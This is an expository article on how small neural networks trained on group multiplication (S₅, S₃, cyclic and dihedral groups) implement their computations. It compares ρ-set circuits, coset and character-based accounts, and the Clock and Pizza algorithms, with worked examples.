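A ρ-set for an irrep ρ is a finite set B of vectors such that ρ(g)b is in B for every b in B and every group element g. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for the two-dimensional irrep of S₃. The smallest ρ-set for the three-dimensional standard irrep of S₄ consists of the four corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose 24 symmetries permute the corners in every possible way. For the standard irrep of S₅, the five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions are the corners of a simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle and tetrahedron. If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is −1/2 for the triangle, −1/3 for the tetrahedron and −1/4 for the simplex.

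Wu and colleagues recovered such shapes directly from trained weights. They show a tetrahedron from a network trained on S₄ and an icosahedron, which has 12 corners, from one trained on A₅.

Every vector belongs to some ρ-set, because applying all the matrices of ρ to it gives a finite set of vectors that the matrices permute. The size of this set is |G| divided by the size of the vector's stabiliser. In the standard irrep of S₅, a randomly chosen vector is fixed only by the identity, so its set has 120 vectors. A corner of the simplex is fixed by 24 elements, so its set has 5.

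Small sets matter because the circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. Five vectors take 25 neurons, but 120 would take 14,400, and the hidden layer has 128. The standard-sign irrep needs at least ten vectors, since its odd permutations reverse the sign and so bring in the negatives of the five corners. (Wu and colleagues connect this difference in size to how often networks learn each irrep.)

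### Building a neuron from two vectors

Each neuron in the circuit has a pair of vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set. Apart from a scale factor, its three functions are:

```
left input       l(x)  =    b · ρ(x)a
right input      r(y)  =  − a · ρ(y)b′
output weight    u(z)  =  − b · ρ(z)b′
```

All the neurons in the circuit share the vector a, which need not belong to the ρ-set. The circuit includes the pairs with b = b′. If several neurons have the same pair, their strengths add up to the same total as for every other pair.

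On the simplex, these formulas give the coset neuron that compares where y sends object 5 with the object that x sends to 1. Let bᵢ be the corner for object i. Since the matrices preserve lengths and angles, b₁ · ρ(x)a equals a · ρ(x⁻¹)b₁, and ρ(x⁻¹)b₁ is the corner for the object that x sends to 1. Likewise, ρ(y)b₅ is the corner for the object that y sends 5 to. If a has dot products 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 with the five corners, the neuron for the pair (b₁, b₅) has the same input values as in the earlier example. Its output weight is −1 for candidates that send 5 to 1 and +1/4 for all others.

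The same reasoning explains coset concentration in general. The left input depends only on ρ(x⁻¹)b. Multiplying x on the left by an element that fixes b leaves this vector unchanged, so the left input is constant on the right cosets of b's stabiliser. Similarly, the right input is constant on the left cosets of the stabiliser of b′. In these circuits the group can move any vector of the ρ-set to any other, so the two stabilisers are conjugate subgroups, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

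Wu and colleagues found the formulas by starting from the single-irrep pattern and looking for more structure. A function that uses only ρ has the form tr[ρ(x)A] for some matrix A. For each neuron, they fitted one such matrix to each of its three functions:

```
l(x)  ≈  tr[ρ(x)A]        r(y)  ≈  tr[ρ(y)B]        u(z)  ≈  tr[ρ(z)C]
```

(Here B is a matrix, not a ρ-set.) They found that C was approximately a positive multiple of BA, a relation they had guessed from a circuit for modular addition. All three matrices also had approximately rank one, so each was close to the product of a column vector and a row vector. For the standard irrep of S₅, this reduces the 16 numbers in each matrix to two vectors of four numbers. One of the vectors in A, the shared vector a, matched one in B and was nearly the same across all the neurons of an irrep. Using a clustering algorithm, they then found that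 the remaining vectors fell into tight groups and that the irrep's matrices permuted their centres.

The neurons share a, so the embeddings need to contain only one vector per input: ρ(x)a for x and ρ(y⁻¹)a for y, as in the 50-neuron coset network.

Later theory supports the structure of the individual neurons. He et al. proved that training drives the three matrices of each neuron to rank one and aligns them, so that C becomes a positive multiple of BA. Their theorem assumes squaring neurons and training on the whole multiplication table. It describes each neuron separately, so it does not establish whether the vectors of different neurons together form a small ρ-set.

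### Why the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹

Putting the three formulas into the network and summing over all pairs gives:

```
score(z | x, y)  =  − Σ  [ b · ρ(z)b′ ] · ReLU[ b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′ ]          b, b′ in B
```

Now define p = ρ(x⁻¹)b and q = ρ(y)b′. As b runs through the ρ-set, p runs through the same set in a different order, because ρ(x⁻¹) only permutes the vectors. The same is true of b′ and q, so the sum can run over p and q instead. The two factors become:

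```
b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′  =  a · p − a · q  =  a · (p − q)

b · ρ(z)b′  =  ρ(x)p · ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)q  =  p · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q
```

The score is therefore:

```
score(z | x, y)  =  − Σ  [ p · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q ] · ReLU[ a · (p − q) ]          p, q in B
```

The expression inside the ReLU no longer contains x or y. Changing either input changes which neurons produce which outputs, but the same outputs occur for every input. The remaining expression is a function of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

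Both requirements on the circuit are necessary for this step. If a pair of vectors were missing, the missing term would correspond to a different *p* and *q* for each input. If *a* differed between pairs, the expression inside the ReLU would still depend on *x* and *y*. Wu and colleagues found networks with each of these defects, and their account fits only about half of the S₅ networks they trained.

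The result is a symmetry in both inputs, which Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. Multiply x on the left by g and y on the right by h. The correct answer changes from xy to gxyh, and every candidate's score moves in the same way:

```
score(gzh | gx, yh)  =  score(z | x, y)

because   (gx)⁻¹ (gzh) (yh)⁻¹  =  x⁻¹ g⁻¹ g z h h⁻¹ y⁻¹  =  x⁻¹zy⁻¹
```

For permutations, g renames the objects' final positions, and h renames the objects at the start. A network with this symmetry treats the renamed problem like the original.

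The architecture doesn't enforce this symmetry. A network that has it produces 1,728,000 logits on S₅, but they take at most 120 distinct values. The margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest incorrect one is also the same for every input, so one input is enough to measure it.

GCR has this symmetry too, because χ(xyz⁻¹) equals χ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) for the irreps of S₅. But the character has the same value at all conjugate elements, while the ρ-set circuit can take different values at them.

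### Multiplying in S₃ with nine neurons

The triangle is small enough to work through by hand. Let its corners be unit vectors b₁, b₂ and b₃ at angles of 120 degrees, and choose a so that a · b₁ = 1, a · b₂ = 0 and a · b₃ = −1. The three products must sum to zero because b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 0. There are nine pairs, so there are nine neurons.

Take x = 213 and y = 321, whose product is 312. Since x sends object 2 to 1, a neuron with b = b₁ has left input a · b₂ = 0. For b₂ and b₃, the left inputs are 1 and −1. Since y sends 1 to 3, a neuron with b′ = b₁ has right input −a · b₃ = 1. For b₂ and b₃, the right inputs are 0 and −1. The table shows the sums before the ReLU.

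| | b′ = b₁ | b′ = b₂ | b′ = b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = b₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| b = b₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b = b₃ | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The three zeros correspond to xy sending 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. Three neurons fire, with outputs 1, 2 and 1. Any other input would also make three neurons fire with these outputs.

The score of z is minus the sum, over all neurons, of the neuron's output times b · ρ(z)b′. This dot product is 1 if z sends the object of b′ to the object of b, and −½ otherwise. For the correct answer, 312, the dot product is −½ for all three active neurons, so the score is ½(1 + 2 + 1) = 2. For z = 321, it is 1 for one neuron with output 1 and −½ for the other two, so the score is −(−½ − 1 + 1) = 0.5.

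| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Candidate z for this input | Circuit's score | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123, the identity | 312 (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| 213, swaps 1 and 2 | 321 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 132, swaps 2 and 3 | 132 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 321, swaps 1 and 3 | 213 | −1 | 0 |
| 231, a rotation | 231 | −1 | −1 |
| 312, a rotation | 123 | −1 | −1 |

Both columns of scores average zero. The sum of their products is 6, and the sums of their squares are 7.5 and 6, so their correlation is 6/√45, or about 0.89, and the character would explain 80% of the variance of these scores. The circuit here has no error, but a researcher who measured this correlation in a trained network might reasonably conclude that the network computed characters with some error. The character gives all three swaps the same score, whereas the circuit scores the third differently from the other two and the same as the rotations.

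This is only an illustration, and the correlation depends on a.

### Why the correct answer wins, and when it ties

Wu and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the maximum at the identity. Terms with p = q contribute nothing to the sum, because a · (p − q) is zero. When x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, these are exactly the terms where the dot product is largest, and the minus sign in front of the sum would otherwise make them count most against the candidate.

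They also prove it for irreps that become a permutation representation when the trivial irrep is added, such as the standard irrep of S₅. A short calculation covers the other irreps as well. It starts from ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. The vectors of a ρ-set add up to zero unless ρ is trivial, because every matrix of ρ leaves their sum unchanged. The terms with u/2 therefore cancel, leaving only the distances |a · p − a · q|. (This also explains why replacing each ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss in the experiment of Stander and colleagues. It doubles the part of the output that matters.)

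Next, arrange the vectors by their dot products with a and consider the gaps between neighbouring values. Let δₖ be the width of the k-th gap and sₖ the sum of all the vectors above it. The distance between two values is the total width of the gaps between them. Collecting the terms by gap gives:

```
score  =  Σₖ  δₖ · [ sₖ · ρ(g)sₖ ]          g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹
```

The matrix ρ(g) preserves the length of sₖ, so each dot product is largest when ρ(g) leaves sₖ unchanged. When g is the identity, this happens for every gap, so no candidate can score higher than the correct answer.

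In the S₃ example, the two gaps have width 1, and the sums above them are b₁ and b₁ + b₂ = −b₃, so the score is b₁ · ρ(g)b₁ + b₃ · ρ(g)b₃. Swapping 1 and 2 leaves b₃ in place, and swapping 2 and 3 leaves b₁ in place. Swapping 1 and 3 scores −1 because it moves both vectors, as the rotations do.

A wrong candidate gets the same score as the correct answer if its matrix ρ(g) leaves all the sums unchanged. Suppose that a · b₁ = a · b₂ = 1 and a · b₃ = −2. Then only one gap is left, with width 3, and the score is 3 b₃ · ρ(g)b₃. This equals 3 for both the identity and the swap of 1 and 2, and −1.5 for the other four elements. The correct answer therefore ties with the candidate that differs from it by this swap. To avoid such ties, all the values must differ, which the coset account also required.

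The correct answer leads by 1.5 times the smallest gap on S₃, and by 1.25 times the smallest gap on the simplex for S₅. If training favors a large lead with small weights, it should therefore also favor values that are well separated.

The simplex also shows that the 50-neuron coset network was larger than necessary. That network used two neurons for each of the 25 tests, one for positive mismatches and one for negative ones. For any candidate z, five tests are relevant, one for each object, and their inputs before the ReLU add up to zero. The positive mismatches therefore have the same total as the negative ones, and measuring only the positive ones is enough. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the 25-neuron circuit gives:

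```
score(z)  =  10  −  ⅝ Σⱼ | v( x⁻¹(z(j)) ) − v( y(j) ) |          j = 1, …, 5
```

Apart from the constant and the scale, this is the coset network's score. The correct answer scores 10, and the next-best candidates score 7.5.

### Two properties that together describe a neuron

Wu and colleagues relate the accounts using three definitions. A function on the group is irrep sparse if it is a combination of the matrix entries of one irrep. It is coset concentrated if it is constant on the left or right cosets of some subgroup with more than one element. It is a projected ρ-set if it has the form f(g) = a · ρ(g)b, where b has a stabiliser with more than one element. They conclude that a function is a projected ρ-set exactly when it is both irrep sparse and coset concentrated.

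One direction follows from the definition, because a · ρ(g)b is a combination of matrix entries of ρ and doesn't change when g is multiplied on the right by an element that fixes b.

The other direction starts with an irrep-sparse function f(g) = tr[ρ(g)A] that is constant on the left cosets of H. Averaging f over each coset doesn't change it, so we can replace A by PA, where P is the average of the matrices ρ(h) over h in H. P projects every vector onto the space of vectors that H leaves unchanged. If that space is a line through a vector b, then every column of PA is a multiple of b, and f(g) = a · ρ(g)b, where a is the vector of those multiples.

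The last step requires the space to be a line, which is not always true. Let h be the swap of objects 1 and 2 in S₅, and let H = {e, h}. In the standard irrep, H fixes every vector in a three-dimensional subspace. The function ½[χ(g) + χ(gh)], where χ is the standard character, is irrep sparse and constant on the left cosets of H. Its matrix is P, which has rank three, so the function can't be written as a · ρ(g)b, whose matrix always has rank one. The published equivalence therefore needs an extra condition, either that the vectors fixed by H form a line or that the matrix has rank one.

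This makes little difference for the trained networks. Stander and colleagues described neurons in S₅ for six types of subgroup. For each type, every irrep in the permutation representation appears only once, so the vectors in that irrep that the subgroup leaves unchanged form a single line. Wu and colleagues also measured the rank directly and found it close to one.

Neither property is enough by itself. The standard character is irrep sparse but not coset concentrated, and the same can be true of a function of the form a · ρ(g)b. In the two-dimensional irrep of S₃, if b lies slightly off the line through a corner of the triangle, no reflection leaves b in place. Its ρ-set therefore has six vectors, and for almost every a the function has six different values.

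In the other direction, the function on S₃ that is 1 when a permutation leaves object 3 in place and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets but is not a projected ρ-set. It equals 1/3 + (2/3) b₃ · ρ(g)b₃, which combines the trivial irrep with the two-dimensional one. Subtracting the constant 1/3 would make it a projected ρ-set. This adjustment doesn't work for the sum of the sign and b₅ · ρ(g)b₅ on S₅, where ρ is the standard irrep, because that sum is constant on the left cosets of A₄ but combines two non-trivial irreps.

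The equivalence applies to one function at a time. It doesn't imply that a neuron's left, right and output functions use matching vectors, that different neurons share a, or that every pair is present. The circuit needs all three properties, and neither earlier account supplied them.

### How much of each earlier account remains

Chughtai and colleagues were right that single irreps organise the weights and that the logits depend on the matrix of the product. The ρ-set circuit's score can be written as tr[ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)M], where M is the sum of the matrices δₖ sₖsₖᵀ. If M were the identity matrix, this score would be the character, and GCR would describe the output correctly. Whether or not M is the identity, the correct answer z = xy wins because ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is then the identity matrix. GCR is wrong about the steps before the output, where the circuit stores one vector for each input instead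 of a matrix and compares dot products instead of multiplying matrix entries.

This form of the score can also be used to check the 2023 measurements. On the simplex, the standard character explains at most about 57% of the variance of the circuit's scores, whatever the choice of a. In the main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign character explained 26% of the logit variance and the standard character 59%. Even if everything else came from the standard irrep, its character would still account for 79% of that irrep's part, so the network's standard neurons can't have formed a single simplex circuit with one shared a. They may have used several vectors, because adding circuits with different values of a can bring M closer to a multiple of the identity. Wu and colleagues found networks in which a varied between the standard neurons, always within a plane. The other S₅ network with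 the same two irreps, where the characters explained 59.3%, is compatible with a single a and a small contribution from the sign irrep.

The coset account is more accurate about individual neurons. Stander and colleagues correctly described what a neuron compares, which subgroups are involved and how its output counts against the candidates in one coset. The ρ-set account adds that the values on the cosets are the dot products of the vector a with the vectors of a ρ-set, which keeps the neuron within one irrep. This constraint matters most for subgroups such as S₃ × S₂, where arbitrary values would usually mix two irreps. The ρ-set account also explains how the neurons combine to give every input the same lead.

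It still describes trained weights without explaining why training produces them. In particular, its formulas assume that each neuron uses a single irrep. The theorem of He and colleagues gives a reason for that assumption, but only for squaring neurons.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says only that trained networks compute the product with a subset of the irreps. This is true of both GCR and the ρ-set circuit because it doesn't specify how the hidden layer works. The Fields Institute's *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, an undated talk abstract, offers a competing unification, claiming that the conflicting circuits all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine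 any whole number from 0 to 14. Coset tests work similarly, since each one narrows down the product and only one permutation satisfies them all. Both unifications could therefore be right about S₅, with the ρ-set formulas specifying the individual weights and the remainder theorem describing how the network combines partial information about the product.

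## Does the picture hold for cyclic groups, which may have no subgroups to use?

S₅ has 156 subgroups, so networks trained on it have many cosets to use. Some cyclic groups have only two subgroups, the identity alone and the whole group. GCR grew out of work on addition in a cyclic group, so a general account of these networks has to cover such groups too.

The letters a, b and c again stand for the two inputs and a candidate answer. In a cyclic group of order n, they are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the correct answer is a + b modulo n.

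### The modular addition algorithm

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 arranged the numbers around several circles, one for each two-dimensional irrep it used. On a circle with frequency m, the number a is at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πm/113. In Chughtai and colleagues' terms, the network multiplies the rotations for a and b and gives each candidate answer c the score cos ω(a + b − c), which is half the irrep's character at a + b − c. It then adds the scores from all its circles.

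Every two-dimensional irrep of C₁₁₃ is faithful, so a single frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first. But the lead is tiny, because the best wrong candidate is off by only 1/113 of a turn and scores 0.9985 instead of 1. Adding frequencies helps because a candidate that is close at one frequency is usually far away at another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves a bound on how many frequencies are needed. For n = 113, the bound guarantees that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4. The required number grows only logarithmically with n.

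### Why a prime order causes trouble

The order of a subgroup divides the order of the group. Since 113 is prime, the only subgroups of C₁₁₃ are the identity alone, whose cosets have one element each, and the whole group, which has a single coset. So a neuron that distinguishes any elements can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup except the identity.

The ρ-set account has the same problem. Only the identity rotation leaves a nonzero vector in place, so the smallest ρ-set for any nontrivial irrep of C₁₁₃ has 113 vectors. The circuit that Wu and colleagues describe needs one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, or 113² = 12,769 neurons for one frequency. The networks of Chughtai and colleagues used several frequencies at once with far fewer neurons (128 hidden neurons in the MLPs and 512 in the transformers).

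A composite order doesn't help much. C₁₁₈ has subgroups with 2 and 59 elements. Its irreps with even frequencies send a and a + 59 to the same matrix, so they don't distinguish the two elements. This reduces the ρ-set to 59 vectors, but that still leaves 3,481 pairs. In S₅, the conjugates of a subgroup supply the information that one subgroup lacks, but in a cyclic group each subgroup's only conjugate is itself. A network that relied on exact cosets would have to combine different subgroups. In C₆₆, for example, the remainders modulo 6 and modulo 11 determine the answer. In C₆₄ no combination works, because every nontrivial subgroup contains 32.

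If a network did have enough neurons for the full ρ-set circuit, its logits would match GCR exactly. The circuit's score is a sum of terms sₖ · ρ(g)sₖ with positive weights. When ρ(g) rotates the plane by an angle θ, each term equals |sₖ|² cos θ for any vector sₖ, so the total is proportional to the character. The embeddings would also match, because the first column of a rotation matrix determines the second, so storing one vector per input is equivalent to storing the whole matrix. The two accounts differ in both logits and embeddings on S₅, but on a cyclic group they can differ only in how the hidden layer does the multiplication.

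### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks do this step in at least two ways. They named the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, because it adds angles as one adds hours on a clock face. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle and works with their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. The two algorithms give different logits:

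```
Clock:   score(c)  =  cos ω(a + b − c)

Pizza:   score(c)  =  | cos( ω(a − b)/2 ) |  ·  cos ω(a + b − c)
```

The extra factor comes from the midpoint's distance to the centre:

```
midpoint  =  cos( ω(a − b)/2 )  ·  ( cos( ω(a + b)/2 ),  sin( ω(a + b)/2 ) )
```

The midpoint lies at half the angle ω(a + b), or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the correct angle in both cases. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, and twice that is 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network can approximate the doubling of an angle t with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. ReLUs can compute these absolute values, so the Pizza needs no multiplication.

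The method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. For a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. In one type, they fixed the attention, which sets how much a transformer draws from each input, so that the network added the two embeddings. When they reduced one such network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance of its logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. With only that circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular values of a − b. An ordinary transformer with learned attention showed no such dependence on a − b.

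They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses should match if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary transformer. When they mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions, they found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock.

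A Clock network and a Pizza network can use the same frequencies, so a list of a network's irreps does not identify its algorithm. These two algorithms may not cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or looped curves that Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

### Adding up neurons as an integral

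Zhong and colleagues ran the hidden layer on all inputs and checked that it doubles angles. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how it does so. They studied the transformers with fixed attention, again with modulus 59 and with 512 hidden neurons in each network.

Almost every neuron in their main network has one dominant frequency and a phase φ, which shifts its wave around the circle. It receives a multiple of cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ), and its output weight for candidate c is a multiple of cos(ωc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase. Apart from the Pizza factor, which is the same for all neurons with that frequency, adding up neurons with every possible phase gives an integral:

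```
∫ ReLU[ cos( ω(a + b)/2 + φ ) ] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ  =  ⅔ cos ω(a + b − c)        φ from −π to π
```

A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by a sum of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the value of the function at the neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of its weights. The main network used four frequencies, with about 128 neurons for each, and its sums were within 3 to 5% of the integrals. The phases were not evenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between them had a mean of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049, only slightly more regular than random placement.

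Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same dominant frequency in its input and output weights, which is the explanation's first condition. In those 100 networks, the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation therefore covers most of the networks well, but about a third did not meet the first condition.

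Numerical integration can also avoid the prime-order problem. The 12,769 neurons are necessary only if the sum over pairs must be exact. The 113 vectors are spaced around a circle, so the sum is close to an integral, which a sample of the pairs can approximate.

The networks of Yip and colleagues have one phase per neuron because they treat both inputs alike. The MLPs of Chughtai and colleagues have separate embeddings, so each neuron can have one phase φ for a and another phase ψ for b. The same calculation then uses an average over both phases:

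```
average of  ReLU[ cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ) ] · cos(ωc + φ + ψ)   =   4/(3π²) · cos ω(a + b − c)
```

The Pizza factor disappears because the average over independent phases is the same for every value of a − b. A network can therefore produce the Clock's logits using only sums and ReLUs, so these logits are not evidence that it multiplies.

Even the networks with fixed attention have logits close to the Clock's. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance of their main network's full logits, and the Pizza formula 86%. They traced this to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually with twice the main frequency. The midpoint on a circle with twice the frequency points in the direction ω(a + b), or the opposite one, so its angle needs no doubling. The second wave contributes a term proportional to −cos ω(a − b) · cos ω(a + b − c), which favours the correct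 answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, which is when the main term is weakest. The combined factor varies much less. For instance, |cos x| ranges from 0 to 1, but |cos x| − 0.42 cos 2x stays between about 0.42 and 0.72.

Zhong and colleagues had seen these extra circles, which they called "accompanying pizzas", and concluded that they hardly affected the final predictions. Both findings can be true, because a term can even out the logits without changing which candidate scores highest.

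### Are Clock and Pizza one algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that transformers with fixed attention and those with learned attention implement the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures to add modulo 59: the two types of transformer, an MLP that adds the two embeddings, and an MLP that concatenates them.

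Their argument starts from neurons that receive cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ). If φ = ψ in every neuron, the neurons with a given frequency receive only the sum of the points for a and b on the circle. Over all inputs, these sums fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases are independent, the neurons keep the two points separate, and the inputs form a torus. Neither shape is the single circle that the Clock would produce, on which all pairs with the same a + b coincide.

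Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then looked at trained networks, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In that network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to the neurons for one frequency, and those inputs formed a disc. Networks with fixed and learned attention also had nearly the same distribution of phases. They differed by 0.03 on a measure that is zero for identical distributions, while the two kinds of MLP differed by 0.29. The MLP with side-by-side embeddings formed a torus, as expected if it sampled pairs of phases.

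This is good evidence that the hidden layers of the two transformers work in similar ways. The evidence for a single algorithm is weaker. The theorem rules out the Clock only for neurons whose input is a function of a plus a function of b, an assumption that excludes any multiplication by the attention mechanism. Trained networks fit this assumption closely but not perfectly. With learned attention, a few neurons also contained a wave in a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

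Their own tests also found that the two transformers differ strongly in how similarly the logits respond to the two embeddings. They attribute this to small differences between φ and ψ. Another possible reason is that changing an embedding slightly also changes the learned attention, which doesn't show up in a comparison of the 59 actual embeddings.

The paper's broadest claim is that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle. That map takes two angles to their sum, which is modular addition, so any network that places its inputs on circles and answers correctly must compute something equivalent. The shared disc is more informative, because a network could have solved the task without it.

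### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues wanted a description that would cover both cyclic and permutation groups. They proposed that neurons in networks trained on cyclic groups respond to approximate cosets, which are sets of elements that activate a neuron similarly but not identically.

A neuron with frequency 11 illustrates the difference between exact and approximate cosets. In C₆₆, moving 6 places changes its angle by one full turn, so all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 get the same value. These numbers form exact cosets with 11 elements each. In C₆₇, moving 6 places changes the angle by only 66/67 of a turn, so the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 get the values 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. An approximate coset consists of a central element and the elements within some number of 6-place steps on either side. The neuron's wave is positive on 33 elements in both groups, which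 form three exact cosets in C₆₆ and one approximate coset in C₆₇.

In this account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify it, as remainders do in the Chinese remainder theorem. McCracken and colleagues tested whether neurons have the form of waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Waves fitted the first layer well in all these networks, and the networks kept 100% accuracy over a wide range of training settings when fitted waves replaced the neurons. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b.

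These results support the claim that neurons are waves, but they are not separate evidence for cosets. The definition allows approximate cosets of any length, so every wave is positive on some approximate coset, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem. On a cyclic group, any function that uses a single two-dimensional irrep is a wave. Approximate coset structure therefore follows from irrep sparsity on these groups, whereas on S₅ coset concentration is an additional property.

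Composite orders allow a better test, because the networks can learn either exact or approximate cosets. With n = 66, all the architectures learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than others. However, McCracken and colleagues report that networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others without exact cosets, and that the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved in much the same way. This suggests that the networks do not depend on exact cosets.

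### Dihedral groups and other intermediate cases

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any finite group will use exact or approximate cosets, but they tested only cyclic groups. In another paper, McCracken, Wei and colleagues reported both kinds of coset in networks trained on dihedral groups.

The geometry of these groups suggests why both should occur. In D₅₉, each reflection forms a two-element subgroup with the identity, and each coset of that subgroup contains one rotation and one reflection. The smallest ρ-set for a two-dimensional irrep has 59 vectors, one on each mirror line. A full circuit would need 3,481 neurons, one for each pair of vectors, so here too a network of the usual size could only use a sample of the pairs. The mirror lines are about 3 degrees apart, so every vector lies within about 1.5 degrees of one. Any function a · ρ(g)b, with fixed vectors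 a and b, is therefore nearly constant on the cosets of some reflection.

Irrep sparsity alone guarantees the form a · ρ(g)b on a cyclic group but not on a dihedral group. A function that uses one two-dimensional irrep of D₅₉ is one wave on the rotations and another on the reflections, and it has this form only if the two waves have equal amplitude. The character, for example, does not have this form, because it is a wave on the rotations and zero on all reflections. Comparing the two amplitudes in trained neurons would be a simple way to check whether the pattern from S₅ extends to dihedral groups.

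He and colleagues ran experiments on another intermediate case, the non-commutative 21-element group C₇ ⋊ C₃. Its one-dimensional irreps take at most three values, so a network has to use the larger ones to solve the task. The group also has three-element subgroups with seven cosets each, which give a ρ-set of seven vectors. A full circuit would need only 49 neurons, so a small network could fit it without approximation.

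## What decides which representations a network learns?

Whether a full ρ-set circuit fits into a small network depends on the size of the smallest set of vectors that the irrep ρ permutes. Wu and colleagues connect this size with how often networks learn each irrep. A good explanation has to fit the frequencies from the 50 runs on S₅, including the large gap between the standard and standard-sign irreps, which have the same dimension.

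### The size of the smallest ρ-set

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues list the smallest ρ-set for each irrep of S₅. A full circuit has as many neurons as the set has ordered pairs, except for the sign irrep, which needs only two neurons.

| Irrep of S₅ | Smallest ρ-set | Stabiliser | Ordered pairs | Frequency in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | A₅ | 4 | high |
| Standard | 5 | S₄ | 25 | high |
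| One five-dimensional irrep | 6 | F₂₀ | 36 | lower |
| Standard-sign | 10 | A₄ | 100 | lower |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | S₃ × S₂ | 100 | lower |
| 6d | 20 | a subgroup of order 6 | 400 | never |

This ranking fits the results better than dimension does, because it puts the two most common irreps first and the missing one last, and it separates standard from standard-sign. The 400 pairs of the six-dimensional irrep would not fit into 128 neurons.

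The number of neurons an irrep needs explains the middle of the ranking less well. One five-dimensional irrep needs 36 neurons, not many more than the standard irrep, while the other needs 100. Networks learned the two at similar rates, although they should have learned the first much more often if the number of neurons were the deciding factor.

Counting pairs also overstates how many neurons standard-sign needs. Its ten vectors are the five corners of a simplex and their negatives. The pairs (b, b′) and (−b, −b′) have the same output weights and opposite inputs to the ReLU, so together they produce an absolute value. A network can keep only the pairs whose first vector is one of the five corners, because the linear parts of the remaining ReLUs still cancel. The smaller network produces the same scores, up to scale, with 50 neurons instead of 100.

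The ranking is also a poor fit for results on other groups. On A₅, the smallest ρ-sets have 5 vectors for the four-dimensional irrep, 6 for the five-dimensional one, and 12 (the corners of an icosahedron) for each three-dimensional one. By this ranking, the three-dimensional irreps should be the rarest. In the eight A₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues, they were the most common, with 3d_a in seven networks and 3d_b in six. The four-dimensional irrep appeared in five networks and the five-dimensional one in three. Eight networks are a small sample, and the threshold for counting an irrep was very low, but these runs give no evidence that small ρ-sets have an advantage.

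A limit on neurons should also matter less in larger networks. A network with 32 neurons has room for a standard circuit but not for a standard-sign circuit, while one with 256 could hold both. Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer's width over this range and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps appeared.

Wu and colleagues proposed their explanation after the S₅ frequencies were public, so its agreement with those frequencies is a fit to known data. A correct prediction for a group on which nobody had yet trained a network would be stronger evidence.

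### The solution with the largest margin

Another approach is to work out which network has the largest margin and assume that training finds it. The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, across all inputs, for weights of a given size. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* for networks with one hidden layer and squaring neurons. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the solution with the largest margin must have the features that Chughtai and colleagues observed, and the correct answer's lead is the same for every input.

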